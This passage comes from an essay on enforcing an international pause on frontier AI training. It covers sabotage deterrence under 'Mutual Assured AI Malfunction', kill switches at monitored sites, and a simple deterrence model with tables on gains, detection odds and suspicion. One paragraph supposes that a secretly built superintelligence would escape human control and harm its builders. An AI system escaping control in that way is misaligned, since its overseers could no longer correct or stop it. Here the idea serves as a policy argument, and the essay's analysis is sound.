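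Some proposals would stop a violation by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, either by disrupting training with secret operations and cyberattacks or by bombing the data center. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

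"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another without any treaty. The paper proposes the threat as a way to deter a race for superintelligence, but members of a pause could use it as a last resort. MIRI's draft agreement also lets its members go as far as destroying AI infrastructure. MIRI expects leaders who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone to be willing to do this, even at the risk of retaliation.

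Sabotage has an advantage over sanctions because it can stop a training run before anyone benefits from it. In the model, it removes the gain from a violation as well as adding a loss. However, an attacker has to find the data center in time, which is hardest for the small, hidden sites that inspectors are likely to miss. Destroying the data center also would not destroy a finished model if someone had already copied it elsewhere.

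The greater danger is escalation. An attack on a data center in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, and might be based on a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain beforehand which actions would provoke which response, place AI infrastructure far from cities and make data centers more transparent. These measures could prevent some misunderstandings and reduce civilian deaths, but they do not remove the temptation to strike early when a rival seems close to success. A government that expects an attack may also become less willing to tell inspectors where its chips are.

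Cutting the power is a less dangerous option at monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that gathering chips into such sites lets someone cut the power to all the chips from one place, and four of the eight proposals they compared include kill switches. The parties could agree to let inspectors use these switches in defined circumstances. The host's police or army could still stop the inspectors, but that would be an open breach, which other governments would find easier to respond to than a disputed sensor reading.

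### A prize too large to give up

Penalties may not work if a government expects superintelligence to give it permanent power over its rivals. With the loss fixed at 30, the threshold in the model rises quickly as the gain grows:

| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

No realistic inspection system could be guaranteed to catch 97% of secret projects. Daley accepts that a country expecting its lead to become decisive and lasting would have little reason to join even a limited monitoring agreement.

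One way to deter a secret project is to make it unlikely to succeed, instead of relying on punishment. Tracking chips and restricting research would make such a project smaller and slower, so a government could expect to gain less from it and inspectors would have longer to find it.

Another reply is that cheating may bring no real gain. If superintelligence built in secret would escape human control, the government that built it would be among the victims. Leaders who believed this would have much less reason to cheat, and a pause would be easier to agree on. But they might believe it only of very powerful systems. They could then agree to a low limit for safety and still see an advantage in secretly going slightly above it, trusting themselves to stop in time.

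Governments may also misjudge what a secret project could achieve, especially after years without legal frontier training. MIRI staff have discussed testing this with a closely supervised international project that would use only as many chips as a cheater might have. They are unsure about the idea because the project might create the danger that the pause is meant to prevent.

### Whether a pause can survive suspicion

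Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, argues that none of this can keep a pause from failing. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he writes that a freeze "fails the moment one suspects defection", because each country has to give up an advantage now without knowing whether its rival has done the same. He prefers rules that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal force and maintaining a direct line for crises.

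Suspicion does weaken a pause, as a small change to the model shows. Suppose a country would lose 10 if it complied while its rival cheated, and would avoid this loss by cheating too. If the country believes its rival will cheat with probability *s*, the threshold rises to (G + 10 × s) ÷ (G + C).

| Suspected chance that the rival is cheating | Chance of being caught needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
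| 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 50% |

In this example, deterrence gets harder as suspicion grows, but a little suspicion does not make it fail. The result would be much worse if a country lost more by falling behind a cheating rival than by being punished. It would then break the pause as soon as it was convinced that its rival was cheating, which is the situation Amir has in mind.

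Whaling is a partial counterexample to his claim. The convention survived decades of suspicion about Soviet cheating, and the countries that left around 1960 did so mainly over their shares of the catch. But members could safely do nothing, because losing whales to a rival did not threaten their survival. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had much higher stakes, yet the United States stayed in it for about five years after accusing Russia of a violation.

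Amir also doubts that outsiders can verify AI limits, because countries cannot inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. This objection is weaker against a limit on computing. The rules he prefers are worth having, but they would not stop anyone from secretly training a more powerful model.

The parties to an AI pause would have far less time to settle an accusation than the parties to the missile treaty had. If a forbidden training run takes three months, five years of negotiation over whether it happened would end long after the run had finished. Inspectors would have to enter the suspected building within days, and the parties would need to agree beforehand on what happens if the host keeps them out.
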